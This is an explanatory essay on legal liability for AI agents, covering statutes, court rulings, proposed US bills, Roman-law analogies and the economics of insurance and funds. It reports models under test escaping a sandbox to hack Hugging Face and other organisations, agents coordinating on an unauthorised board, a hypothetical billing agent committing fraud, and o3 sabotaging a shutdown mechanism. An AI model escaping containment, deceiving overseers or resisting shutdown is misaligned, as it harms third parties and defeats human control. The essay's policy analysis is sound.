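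The EU's AI Act sets duties of oversight but gives victims no right to compensation. Developers of *high-risk* systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, must design them so that people can oversee and stop them. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee them, follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and generally keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as machinery. A purchasing agent that only orders lamps is not high-risk, so its owner would have none of these duties.

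Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This covers both the developer of a downloaded model and a user who retrains it. But the statute doesn't make any of them strictly liable. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause the harm, or that someone else was more at fault. So a careful shop could still defeat a negligence claim over the stolen price list.

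Courts elsewhere have rejected similar excuses without a special statute. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a customer about a discount. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and found the airline responsible for the chatbot just as it was for the rest of its website.

Schneier reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows above search results. Google had argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google trains the model, runs the service and chooses to display the summaries, so the court did not need to work out how control was divided among several companies.

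The financial stakes of the ruling depend on how often an error harms someone. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of summaries and calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong ones every second. His figure is too high because it assumes every search yields a summary. Most errors are harmless, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. If higher German courts uphold the ruling, Google will have a reason to correct such errors or show fewer summaries.

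### When models under test broke into other companies

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes a test OpenAI ran in early July 2026 to see how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' cybersecurity safeguards and placed them in a *sandbox*, a closed testing environment whose only link to the outside was through another company's software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and carried out about 17,000 actions there in less than two days.

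Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI reported on 21 July that its models were responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Anthropic then reviewed its own test records and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected. Two of the organisations had not noticed, and they might never have known whom to sue if Anthropic had not kept and read its transcripts.

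OpenAI was clearly the owner in the Hugging Face case, because it had trained the models, set up the test and chosen the safeguards. It is much less clear what a victim could sue for.

The obvious statute to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, under which victims can sue and prosecutors can bring charges. One provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Cohen and colleagues argue that OpenAI's conduct could fit this provision because the company set highly capable models to exploit software flaws, turned safeguards off and left a connection to the internet in place.

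The argument's weak point is that the access must be intentional, while recklessness is enough for the damage. OpenAI meant the models to stay in the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues cite two precedents, neither of which quite covers this. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers and did more damage than he had planned. But he had released it to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker had deliberately sent the software update that damaged customers' vehicles. As of August 2026, no court had decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

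The statute also bars civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim would do better to challenge how OpenAI ran the test than how it trained the models.

An ordinary negligence claim would not require Hugging Face to prove intent. It could argue that a reasonable company would not have relied on a single piece of outside software to contain models whose hacking ability it was testing. If California law applied, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the models acted autonomously. But Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly the cost of investigating and rebuilding its systems, and American courts often refuse damages for purely economic loss, as they did for the dockworkers after the Dali hit the bridge. Courts could also differ on whether copied or altered data counts as damaged property.

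Hugging Face might also sue the supplier of the faulty software, but that claim seems weaker because the supplier did not choose to use its product as a barrier against hacking models. The revised European directive would not help Hugging Face, because it protects only individuals and covers only products on the market.

The case against Anthropic would rest more on ordinary carelessness, because a checklist could catch a mistake like connecting a test to the internet. The models' behaviour may also matter. In a September 2026 assessment, by which time the number of incidents had risen to four, Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that they were attacking real systems. A court would have to decide whether the company should have expected this. The July disclosures make it harder for any developer to argue that such behaviour in a later test was unforeseeable.

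Cohen and colleagues advise companies to keep a record whenever they decide to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved the decision. A documented analysis could defeat an accusation of recklessness, but a poor one could help the victim.

### Existing law or a new statute

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules would. In June 2026 the president ordered the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. In September AI companies signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). His description does not suggest that a victim could sue over a breach.

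Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate", an aim that goes further than existing law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, also reports a warning from the law professor Gabriel Weil that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

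Weil's point is strongest for offences that depend on intent. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* imagines a struggling hospital whose agent prepares its bills to the government. The hospital tells the agent to maximise income and obey the law. After some months the agent concludes that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts entering false billing codes. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and no employee knew. The government could probably still recover the overpayment, but if repayment is the hospital's only risk, it has little reason to check the bills.

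Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close this gap for hacking. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking statute to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. Under the bill, as described in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent hacking, and knew or should have known that the agent was capable of it.

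For OpenAI in July, the developer's test would be easier to meet than the operator's. The company knew that its models might be able to hack, since it was measuring that ability, so the dispute would be about whether the sandbox was a reasonable precaution. The operator's test is weaker because it requires actual knowledge. Like other knowledge rules, it favours an operator that never reads its agent's logs. Applying a "should have known" test to operators as well would remove most of that advantage.

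Representative Lori Trahan's proposed Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act focuses on developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them. It would also hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Under that rule, Hugging Face would not need to show what was wrong with the sandbox.

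None of this is law. Hawley and Murphy announced their bill on 1 October 2026. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports only a plan to introduce it. Trahan released hers as a discussion draft on 7 October. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats, who take control of both houses that month, plan legislation on when AI companies are responsible for harm, but *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) names no particular bill.

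Other proposals divide responsibility differently. Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, with the Democrat Richard Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, so victims could bring product liability claims against the companies behind them. A draft called the Trump America AI Act would instead place a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Stan reported in September 2026, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators were also working on a duty of care for AI firms in a bill that would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill could displace California's statute.

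### Does an AI agent need the law of agency?

When one person (the agent) acts for another (the *principal*), the law of agency determines what the agent may do, whom the agent must serve and when the agent's acts bind the principal. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses this law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong when people delegate to AI. An AI agent may have information that the person relying on it lacks. It may also exceed its authority, serve someone else's interests, or pass the work to other agents.

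Kolt also argues that the usual ways of controlling agents may work poorly with AI. A principal can pay a human agent a bonus, monitor the work, or dismiss and sue an agent who cheats. An AI agent has no use for a bonus and no money to pay damages, and it may act too quickly and for reasons too obscure for a person to follow. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal arrangements that make agents' activity visible and assign liability for it. The argument does not depend on treating software as an agent in the strict legal sense.

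American law does not treat an AI agent as an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement of Agency describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A legal agent must consent to act for a principal and owe the principal duties, and software can do neither. Vicarious liability is similarly hard to apply, because it makes an employer liable for an employee's tort, and a program has no duty of care to breach.

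Many lawyers see no need for the comparison. If a company's tool hurts someone, the victim can claim that the company used it carelessly or that the manufacturer sold it with a defect. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to deal with new situations. But he did not think it sufficient in every case, and he proposed that Congress let people sue developers and deployers over their agents' cyberattacks and make both strictly liable when those attacks cause serious injury or death.

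The practical disagreement is over harm that nobody could have prevented by reasonable care. The shop whose agent copied the supplier's price list might have tested the agent, limited its permissions and read its logs. In that case, if the law treats the agent as a tool, the shop was not negligent and owes nothing. The developer may owe nothing either, because one bad act does not prove a defect and the loss is purely economic. If the law treats the agent like an employee, the shop pays. Schneier supports that result, arguing that a company that would be liable for human staff should not escape liability by replacing them with software. Otherwise, the law would give companies a financial reason to use AI even where people do the job more safely.

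The comparison with employees also helps with an agent that breaks its instructions. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that a rogue agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal, without malice, by methods that nobody authorised. An employee who uses forbidden methods to do the employer's work is often still within the scope of employment, as the courier's driver was when he jumped the light. An agent that steals a price list to find the shop a cheaper lamp is in a similar position. It is harder to say when an agent has acted outside its job, because courts decide this for employees partly by looking at their motives. For an agent, courts could instead ask whether the act served the task the deployer set.

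Agency law is most useful for enforcing loyalty, which accident law barely covers. A shopping assistant could steer its user to the seller that pays the highest commission without damaging anything or injuring anyone. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, formally introduced on 21 July 2026, deals with agents that act for consumers online. The June draft would require these agents to act in the user's best interest and to show websites that they have valid authorisation, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Both duties come from the law on human agents, and Congress can impose them on the company that provides the assistant without deciding the assistant's legal status. Some writers would go further and give AI agents their own assets to pay claims from.

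### How contracts move the cost

Whatever the legal rule, developers and deployers can shift much of the cost between themselves by contract. Standard terms for AI services often limit what the developer owes a customer to about a year's fees. A shop that pays 200 a month could then recover at most 2,400 of its losses on the lamps, even if the model's error plainly caused them. Contracts may also contain an *indemnity*, a promise to cover claims that other people bring. Developers commonly promise to cover copyright claims against business customers over the model's output, while customers promise to cover claims that arise from how they use the model.

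These terms do not bind people who never agreed to them, and the European directive does not let a manufacturer use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. But an indemnity still determines who finally pays, and so who has a reason to be careful.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each month of causing a stranger 1,000 in harm if nobody takes precautions. The developer can halve that risk by testing the agent better, which costs 20 per agent. The deployer can also halve it by setting tighter permissions, at the same cost.

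| Who takes precautions | Cost | Risk | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| One of them | 20 | 5% | 70 |
| Both | 40 | 2.5% | **65** |

If the deployer has promised to cover every claim, it tightens the permissions, because that costs 20 and saves 50. Testing would save it another 25, so it should be willing to pay the developer an extra 20 for a well-tested model. But if the deployer cannot tell which models are well tested, the developer skips the testing to save 20, and the total stays at 70.

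Splitting the loss equally does not solve the problem. Once one party has taken its precaution, the other would have to spend 20 to cut its half of the expected loss by 12.5, so it does nothing. A rule that puts the whole loss on whichever party skipped its precaution works better, because each party would then choose between spending 20 on its precaution and expecting to pay 50. But the court would have to know what each party should have done, and victims would bear the expected loss of 25 that remains when both are careful.

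As Sykes found for employers, the choice of defendant matters most when one party cannot pay. Suppose the deployer has only 300. If the victim can sue only the deployer, the deployer expects to pay 30 without precautions and 35 with them, so it takes none. The developer has no reason to test either, and the risk stays at 10%. If the victim can also recover the missing 700 from the developer, the developer expects to pay 70 without testing. An indemnity from the deployer would not reduce that amount, because the deployer's 300 has already gone to the victim. Testing lowers the developer's total expected cost to 55. The developer could save more by building spending limits into the product, or by refusing to supply deployers that give their agents unlimited access to accounts.

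## Surrender and separate funds applied to AI agents

A Roman master could end a claim by giving up the slave who had done the damage. In SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), the technology lawyer Andrew Katz speculated that a person harmed by a robot might likewise take ownership of it. A robot costs money to replace, so its owner would lose something by surrendering it. An AI agent is only software, so its owner's loss depends on what the owner has to hand over.

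### What an owner could surrender

Surrender capped a master's loss at the slave's value, but an AI agent can be copied, and a copy is worth almost nothing. If a shop's purchasing agent did 40,000 in damage, the shop could give the victim the agent's instructions, memory and settings and have an identical agent at work the same afternoon. The shop would therefore have no financial reason to supervise the agent. Surrendering a slave at least removed him from the household that had failed to control him, whereas the shop would keep using an identical agent.

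Surrendering the model itself would mean handing over its *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, and deleting every other copy, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reported in Fortune (2023). The developer of such a model would rather pay a claim of 40,000, or even 2 million, than surrender it. Surrender would cap the developer's liability only in a disaster. If the model did 5 billion in damage, the developer could hand it over and leave the victims with software that they might be unable to sell or run safely. A deployer usually could not surrender the model, because it does not own the weights. The developer of a model that people have already downloaded could not do so either, because they would still have copies.

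A court could instead ban the owner from running the model for a time, with the length of the ban matched to the harm. If a shop earns 1,000 a day from its agent, a forty-day ban costs it as much as 40,000 in damages. But the victim gets nothing from a ban, and the shop's customers may suffer too.

The owner could also hand over the profits. This would discourage profitable harm, such as training a model on stolen data, but most accidents earn the owner nothing. An agent that saves a shop 3,000 a year can still cause 2 million in damage.

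Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, treats compulsory insurance as the modern counterpart of noxal liability and expects the ceiling on liability to depend on the technology's market value or its financial benefit. Either measure would bring back the Roman problem of the cheap slave, because an agent that costs 200 a month may do as much damage as one that costs 20,000.

### Court and agency orders to delete models

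The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete models. In 2019 it ordered the political data firm Cambridge Analytica to destroy information the firm had gathered deceptively through a Facebook app. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the order also covered any algorithms derived from that information.

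Everalbum, a photo storage company, had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Its settlement gave it ninety days to delete the resulting models. Mintz (2024) reports that the company, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed the deletion in January 2022. Later settlements covered the weight-loss company WW and its children's app Kurbo, the education company Edmodo, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In the Kurbo case, the FTC did not even allege that the company had trained a model on the children's data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

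Rite Aid's case is the closest to a wrong committed by an agent, because it concerned how the company used AI as well as how it collected data. Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement required deletion and barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

Unlike noxal surrender, a deletion order does not let the company pay to keep the model. Like the English deodand, it gives the victim nothing. The FTC may find deletion more attractive because its power to recover money is limited. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that one of the agency's main powers did not let it make companies repay past profits. Jotwell summarises an argument that the FTC can still order deletion because it controls future conduct and is not a payment.

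Supporters of deletion argue that a company allowed to keep its model would keep the gains from its wrong. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as World Privacy Forum reports. But losing the gains only if caught is a weak deterrent. If a model costs 30 to train on improperly obtained photos and would earn 100, a company with a 20% chance of losing it before it earns anything still expects a profit of 50. The plan becomes unprofitable only if that chance exceeds 70%. Everalbum's settlement included no fine, according to LexBlog, so it did nothing to offset the chance of escaping detection.

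It is hard to know how much the orders changed other companies' behaviour, since Everalbum's report proves only that Everalbum itself obeyed. CyberScoop cites experts who consider deletion effective because it damages a company's business model. That is plausible for a small company with one product, but LexBlog argues that a large one could absorb the loss of an AI model or two and rebuild them in days or weeks. The largest generative models are an exception, because retraining them from scratch without the disputed data is impractical, according to *AI model disgorgement* by Achille, Kearns and colleagues.

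When a developer has to delete a model, the penalty depends on what the model costs to replace, which may have little to do with the harm. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues that deletion would probably be disproportionate in cases such as the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI. He would have courts consider what the defendant knew, how much each side would suffer, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough (Wilf-Townsend 2025). This would avoid destroying a valuable model over a minor wrong, but it would also leave a large developer with little reason to fear deletion for ordinary carelessness.

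Deletion can also harm innocent firms while having little effect on the wrongdoer, because several companies may depend on the same model (Lee 2025, *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*). Rite Aid, for example, had obtained its system from another company.

### The digital peculium and electronic persons

Unlike software, a fund has a definite value in money. In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo considered giving AI systems a "digital peculium", a sum that would be used to meet claims from their transactions, as a slave's fund was. Katz had already outlined a similar scheme in the SCL article. Owners could register an agent and set aside a fund for it, and their liability for its contracts would normally be limited to that fund. Owners of unregistered agents would be strictly liable without that limit. The register would show each agent's owner, the size of its fund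 and the claims that might still be made against the fund, and a financial institution would guarantee the money.

The register would give creditors information that was hard to get about a Roman fund. Katz also asked what had stopped a master from taking the money back before judgment, a problem the guarantee would help with. He did not propose the limit as general protection against accident claims, because he expected exceptions for fraud and for dangerous goods that killed or injured someone.

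A fund does not require the agent to be a legal person, since a slave's peculium belonged to his master. In February 2017 the European Parliament went further and asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The resolution listed this as one long-term option, alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

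More than 150 experts in robotics, AI and law objected in a 2018 open letter, arguing that the idea overestimated what robots could do and that no existing form of legal personality suited them. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that people could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability, leaving victims to sue a defendant with little or no money. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because harm from them nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

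Heine and Quintavalla, in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, think writers on the digital peculium have borrowed too little from Roman law, and suggest modern uses for the praetors' other actions against masters. An owner would be fully liable for the tasks it had given its AI, while the producer or programmer might be liable for acts outside those tasks. If a person and an AI system worked so closely that nobody could tell which had caused a breach of contract, the owner would pay because the owner had benefited from their work. If several companies' pricing systems learned to collude, their owners would pay into a common pool for the victims.

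These rules would give owners more reason to supervise than a fund alone. The rule about collusion is especially useful, because a company would pay for a price-fixing arrangement that none of its staff had agreed to. Heine and Quintavalla also count the master's reduced need to monitor as an advantage of the fund. They leave harm outside contracts largely to insurance.

Historians disagree about whether Rome moved from full to limited liability or the other way round. Heine and Quintavalla conclude that legislators can start with either. Starting with limited liability lets companies experiment without fear of bankruptcy, and starting with full liability protects the people who deal with them. Starting with limited liability seems riskier for AI agents, because experiments with them can injure people who never agreed to take part.

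### A company run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most detailed recent proposal. It imagines a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in this chain connected her house to a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

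Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems. *Thin identity* means linking each act of an AI system to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. *Thick identity* means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the system that did the harm. They illustrate the second problem with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care what happens to her, Betty has no reason to behave.

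Their solution to both is the *A-corp*, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and a public register would name its owners. It would act through a secure digital key. The AI system in charge could give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100, and a supplier's software could check the permission before accepting an order. The A-corp would be liable for everything that agents did under its credentials. Unlike an employer, it could not avoid liability by arguing that an agent had acted outside its job.

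This is a good answer to the problem of thin identity, because the register would tell a victim whom to sue if the agent used its credentials. An agent that broke into a system might not use them, so Arbel and colleagues would eventually require registration and make businesses check the credentials of agents they deal with.

They also claim that the law must give AI agents incentives of their own. A large retailer cannot foresee or prevent every crime by its staff, so the law punishes the employee as well. A careful owner also cannot predict everything an AI agent will do, and checking every step would cancel the benefit of using one. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so if an A-corp had to pay damages from its own assets, the AI systems running it would have fewer resources for their goals. This would give them reason to avoid harm and to share control only with agents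 whose goals matched theirs, since A-corps that chose badly would run out of money.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject disciplining software with penalties designed for people. They would use agency law to identify the harms to prevent, then prevent them through engineering. For example, a payment service can refuse any order above an agent's limit, whether or not the agent responds to incentives. This is clearly the better method for dangers that someone has foreseen, but the case for incentives is stronger for those nobody thought to block.

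An A-corp could also protect the company behind it. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit owners' losses to what they had put in, partly to encourage registration. Owners would still be liable for their own negligence, and courts could make them pay personally ("pierce the veil") if they had committed fraud, mixed their money with the A-corp's or given it too little capital. Arbel and colleagues argue that further liability would deter nothing where the owner could not practicably have prevented the harm. But full liability would still give the owner a reason not to use an agent whose risks outweigh its benefits.

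Piercing the veil is also an uncertain remedy. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had split his business into ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. One of the cabs badly injured a pedestrian. The court held that the companies' lack of money was not enough to make the owner personally liable. It would be easier to create another A-corp than another taxi company, which needs cabs to operate. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage owners from creating too many A-corps, but this would work only if the law set those costs high enough. They would accept wider liability if experience showed a need for it.

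The law professor Lynn LoPucki would instead ban companies run by algorithms, because he expects criminals to be their main users. A ban would do little about the problem the register is meant to solve, which is agents that act without a company.

### A purchasing agent with a fund of 50,000

Suppose a shop gives its purchasing agent a fund of 50,000. The agent orders custom-made lamps and then wrongly cancels the order, which costs the supplier 40,000. While checking stock levels elsewhere, it breaks into the controls of a cold store and switches off the freezers, spoiling 2 million worth of food. The owner of the food has never dealt with the shop. Assume the shop is legally responsible for both losses and could pay them.

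| What the fund limits | Supplier receives | Owner of the food receives | Shop pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract debts only | 40,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,040,000 |
| All claims, supplier paid first | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| All claims, shared in proportion | 980 | 49,020 | 50,000 |

The first row follows the Roman division between contracts and wrongs, but gives no right to surrender the agent. In the other two rows, the shop pays about 2.5% of the harm. Sharing the fund also defeats its original purpose, because a supplier who relied on 50,000 of cover for a 40,000 order gets almost nothing.

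The shop would probably choose a fund of about this size, because only its suppliers could insist on a larger one. The fund would therefore reflect the size of the agent's contracts rather than the damage it could do elsewhere. The shop might also withdraw money as profit while the business was doing well. Existing law can reverse transfers made to cheat creditors, but not every earlier withdrawal.

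Now suppose the fund limits all claims and the yearly risk of these losses is 10% without oversight. Basic oversight costs 20,000 a year and lowers the risk to 4%, and full oversight costs 50,000 a year and lowers it to 1%. The shop's expected yearly costs are as follows.

| Fund | No oversight | Basic | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000, set by the shop | **5,000** | 22,000 | 50,500 |
| 500,000, set by a regulator | 50,000 | **40,000** | 55,000 |
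| 2 million, set by a regulator | 200,000 | 100,000 | **70,000** |

If the shop chooses the size of the fund, it does not supervise the agent. Basic oversight becomes worthwhile once the fund exceeds about 333,000, and full oversight once it exceeds 1 million. A regulator could therefore get full oversight without requiring the whole 2 million, but it would have to estimate how much damage such an agent might do. It would also have to stop the shop from dividing the work among several agents with smaller funds. Even a careful small shop may not have 1 million to set aside.

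The shop could pay an insurer a yearly premium to provide the money. If the insurer covered 2 million and could observe the shop's level of oversight, it would charge about 200,000, 80,000 or 20,000 accordingly. The shop's totals would match the last row, so it would choose full oversight. If the insurer charged everyone the same, oversight would save the shop nothing. If the insurer chose the amount of cover, it might also offer far less than 2 million, since it does not bear losses above its limit. It is better placed to judge the shop's care than to decide how much protection strangers should have.

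### Where the comparison with slaves breaks down

Slaves were people, and Heine and Quintavalla warn against treating Roman slavery as a blueprint, as does Deibel. The comparison is also weaker in practice because liability rules were not the only thing preventing harm in Rome. A slave could fear punishment and understand that an act was wrong, so he might hold back even if his master was not watching.

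Scholars dispute whether anything similar holds for AI agents. Heine and Quintavalla think legal incentives are useless for AI systems themselves. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent need not feel fear, as long as it changes its behaviour when a penalty would interfere with its goal. They have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to different legal penalties. But a model that reacts to a stated penalty in a simulation may behave differently when the penalty is a judgment several years away, since an agent that will finish its task today loses nothing if a court empties the fund later.

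An agent that responds to penalties may also try to evade them. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The threat of a sanction could similarly lead an agent to hide a wrong rather than refrain from it, and the owner would then need to supervise it more closely.

A slave also had a stake in his fund, because he might use it to buy his freedom. An AI purchasing agent gains nothing from a growing balance unless it has some use for the money. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an A-corp could reward agents by letting them spend some of its resources on their own goals, but admit that the owner might prefer to take the money as dividends. An owner that allowed this would have to watch what the agents bought, since it had not chosen their goals.

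Copying also complicates the Roman rule that liability followed a slave to his new master. Everyone could see which man had moved, but if a developer updates a model, a deployer changes its instructions and ten other companies copy the result, there may be no single wrongdoer for liability to follow. However, a mistake by one copy shows that the others may make it too. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in one agent can correct it in thousands, whereas a master who learned that one slave was careless with fire knew little about the rest of his household.

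Any limit on liability is also harder to set when many agents act together, as it was in Rome when several slaves committed one theft. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had a separate fund of 50,000, the victim could claim up to 35 million. If the law treated them as a single agent, the limit would be 50,000 however many took part.

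## Strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI developers and deployers

If the law sets no limit on liability, courts don't have to count agents or value funds, because someone owes the whole loss however many agents caused it. The law must still specify whether the developer or the deployer pays, and ensure that party has the money.

### Damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable. In Noema, he compares their work to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, in Tech Policy Press, gives the usual reason for imposing strict liability for blasting, which is that a serious risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care.

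In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. An accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, and after human extinction nobody could sue. He would therefore use punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

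Suppose a weakness in a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $50 million. Under ordinary strict liability, a developer with assets of $50 billion expects to pay only about $10 million a year, half for each kind of accident. If courts add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer expects to pay about $1 billion more a year, which matches the expected loss from the catastrophe.

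A developer might respond by preventing only the small accidents. A filter that halved these accidents would save the developer about $500 million a year, even if it prevented only $2.5 million of harm and left the catastrophe just as likely. Weil accepts this objection and would give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. If the best ways of preventing the small accident did nothing to prevent the catastrophe, the developer would owe no punitive damages.

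The proposal also depends on small accidents happening first, and Weil concedes that it can't adequately deter a catastrophe that is unlikely to be preceded by them. A court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the chance in the example were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would be $100 billion. The best reply is that current law in effect treats the uncompensated part of this risk as zero, which is surely wrong too.

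American law would have to change a good deal to allow the award in the example, which is two hundred times the victim's loss. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional.

Near-miss damages would give developers a strong reason to test models before release and fix the causes of minor accidents, but also a strong reason to hide those accidents, since admitting to a loss of $50 million could cost $10 billion. The proposal therefore needs a heavy penalty for concealment, of the kind Arlen and Kraakman recommend for other companies.

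### When the developer pays for what careful deployers leave

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose dividing liability differently. A careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears his own loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if its robot had no defect. They call this *manufacturer residual liability*. For an AI agent, the operator would normally be the deployer and the manufacturer the developer.

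The rule covers accidents caused by a robot's decisions, including bad decisions in situations nobody foresaw. It assumes the operator has some control, if only by maintaining the robot or responding to its warnings. Most deployers of AI agents meet this condition because they set the agents' permissions.

In the model, a manufacturer that spends *r* on research reduces expected accident losses to *A/r*, where *A* depends on how often people use the robot, how careful they are and how much harm an accident does. The manufacturer bears all of these losses when everyone else is careful, so it minimises

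*r + A/r*,

which gives *r = √A*. If *A* is 10,000, it spends 100 on research and expects to pay 100 in damages. A manufacturer that had to pay only a quarter of the losses would spend 50, accidents would cost 200, and the total would rise from 200 to 250.

The manufacturer adds its expected damages to the price, so safer robots cost less than dangerous ones, and operators have a reason to use robots less when the risk is high. This should work better for a hosted AI model, whose developer can charge for each task, than for a robot sold at a single price, and it can't work for a model that people download for free.

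In the earlier example, an agent had a 10% chance each month of causing 1,000 in harm, and the developer's testing and the deployer's tighter permissions could each halve that risk at a cost of 20. Assume both can pay and neither can see what the other does.

| Who pays | Developer tests | Deployer tightens permissions | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Yes | No | 70 |
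| Deployer alone | No | Yes | 70 |
| Each pays half | Only one of them acts | Only one of them acts | 70 |
| Deployer if careless, otherwise developer | Yes | Yes | **65** |
| The same, but the deployer has promised to cover the developer | No | Yes | 70 |

Under residual liability, the deployer spends 20 to avoid an expected loss of at least 50. The developer then faces the remaining risk alone. It expects to pay 20 + 25 = 45 if it tests and 50 if it doesn't, so it tests.

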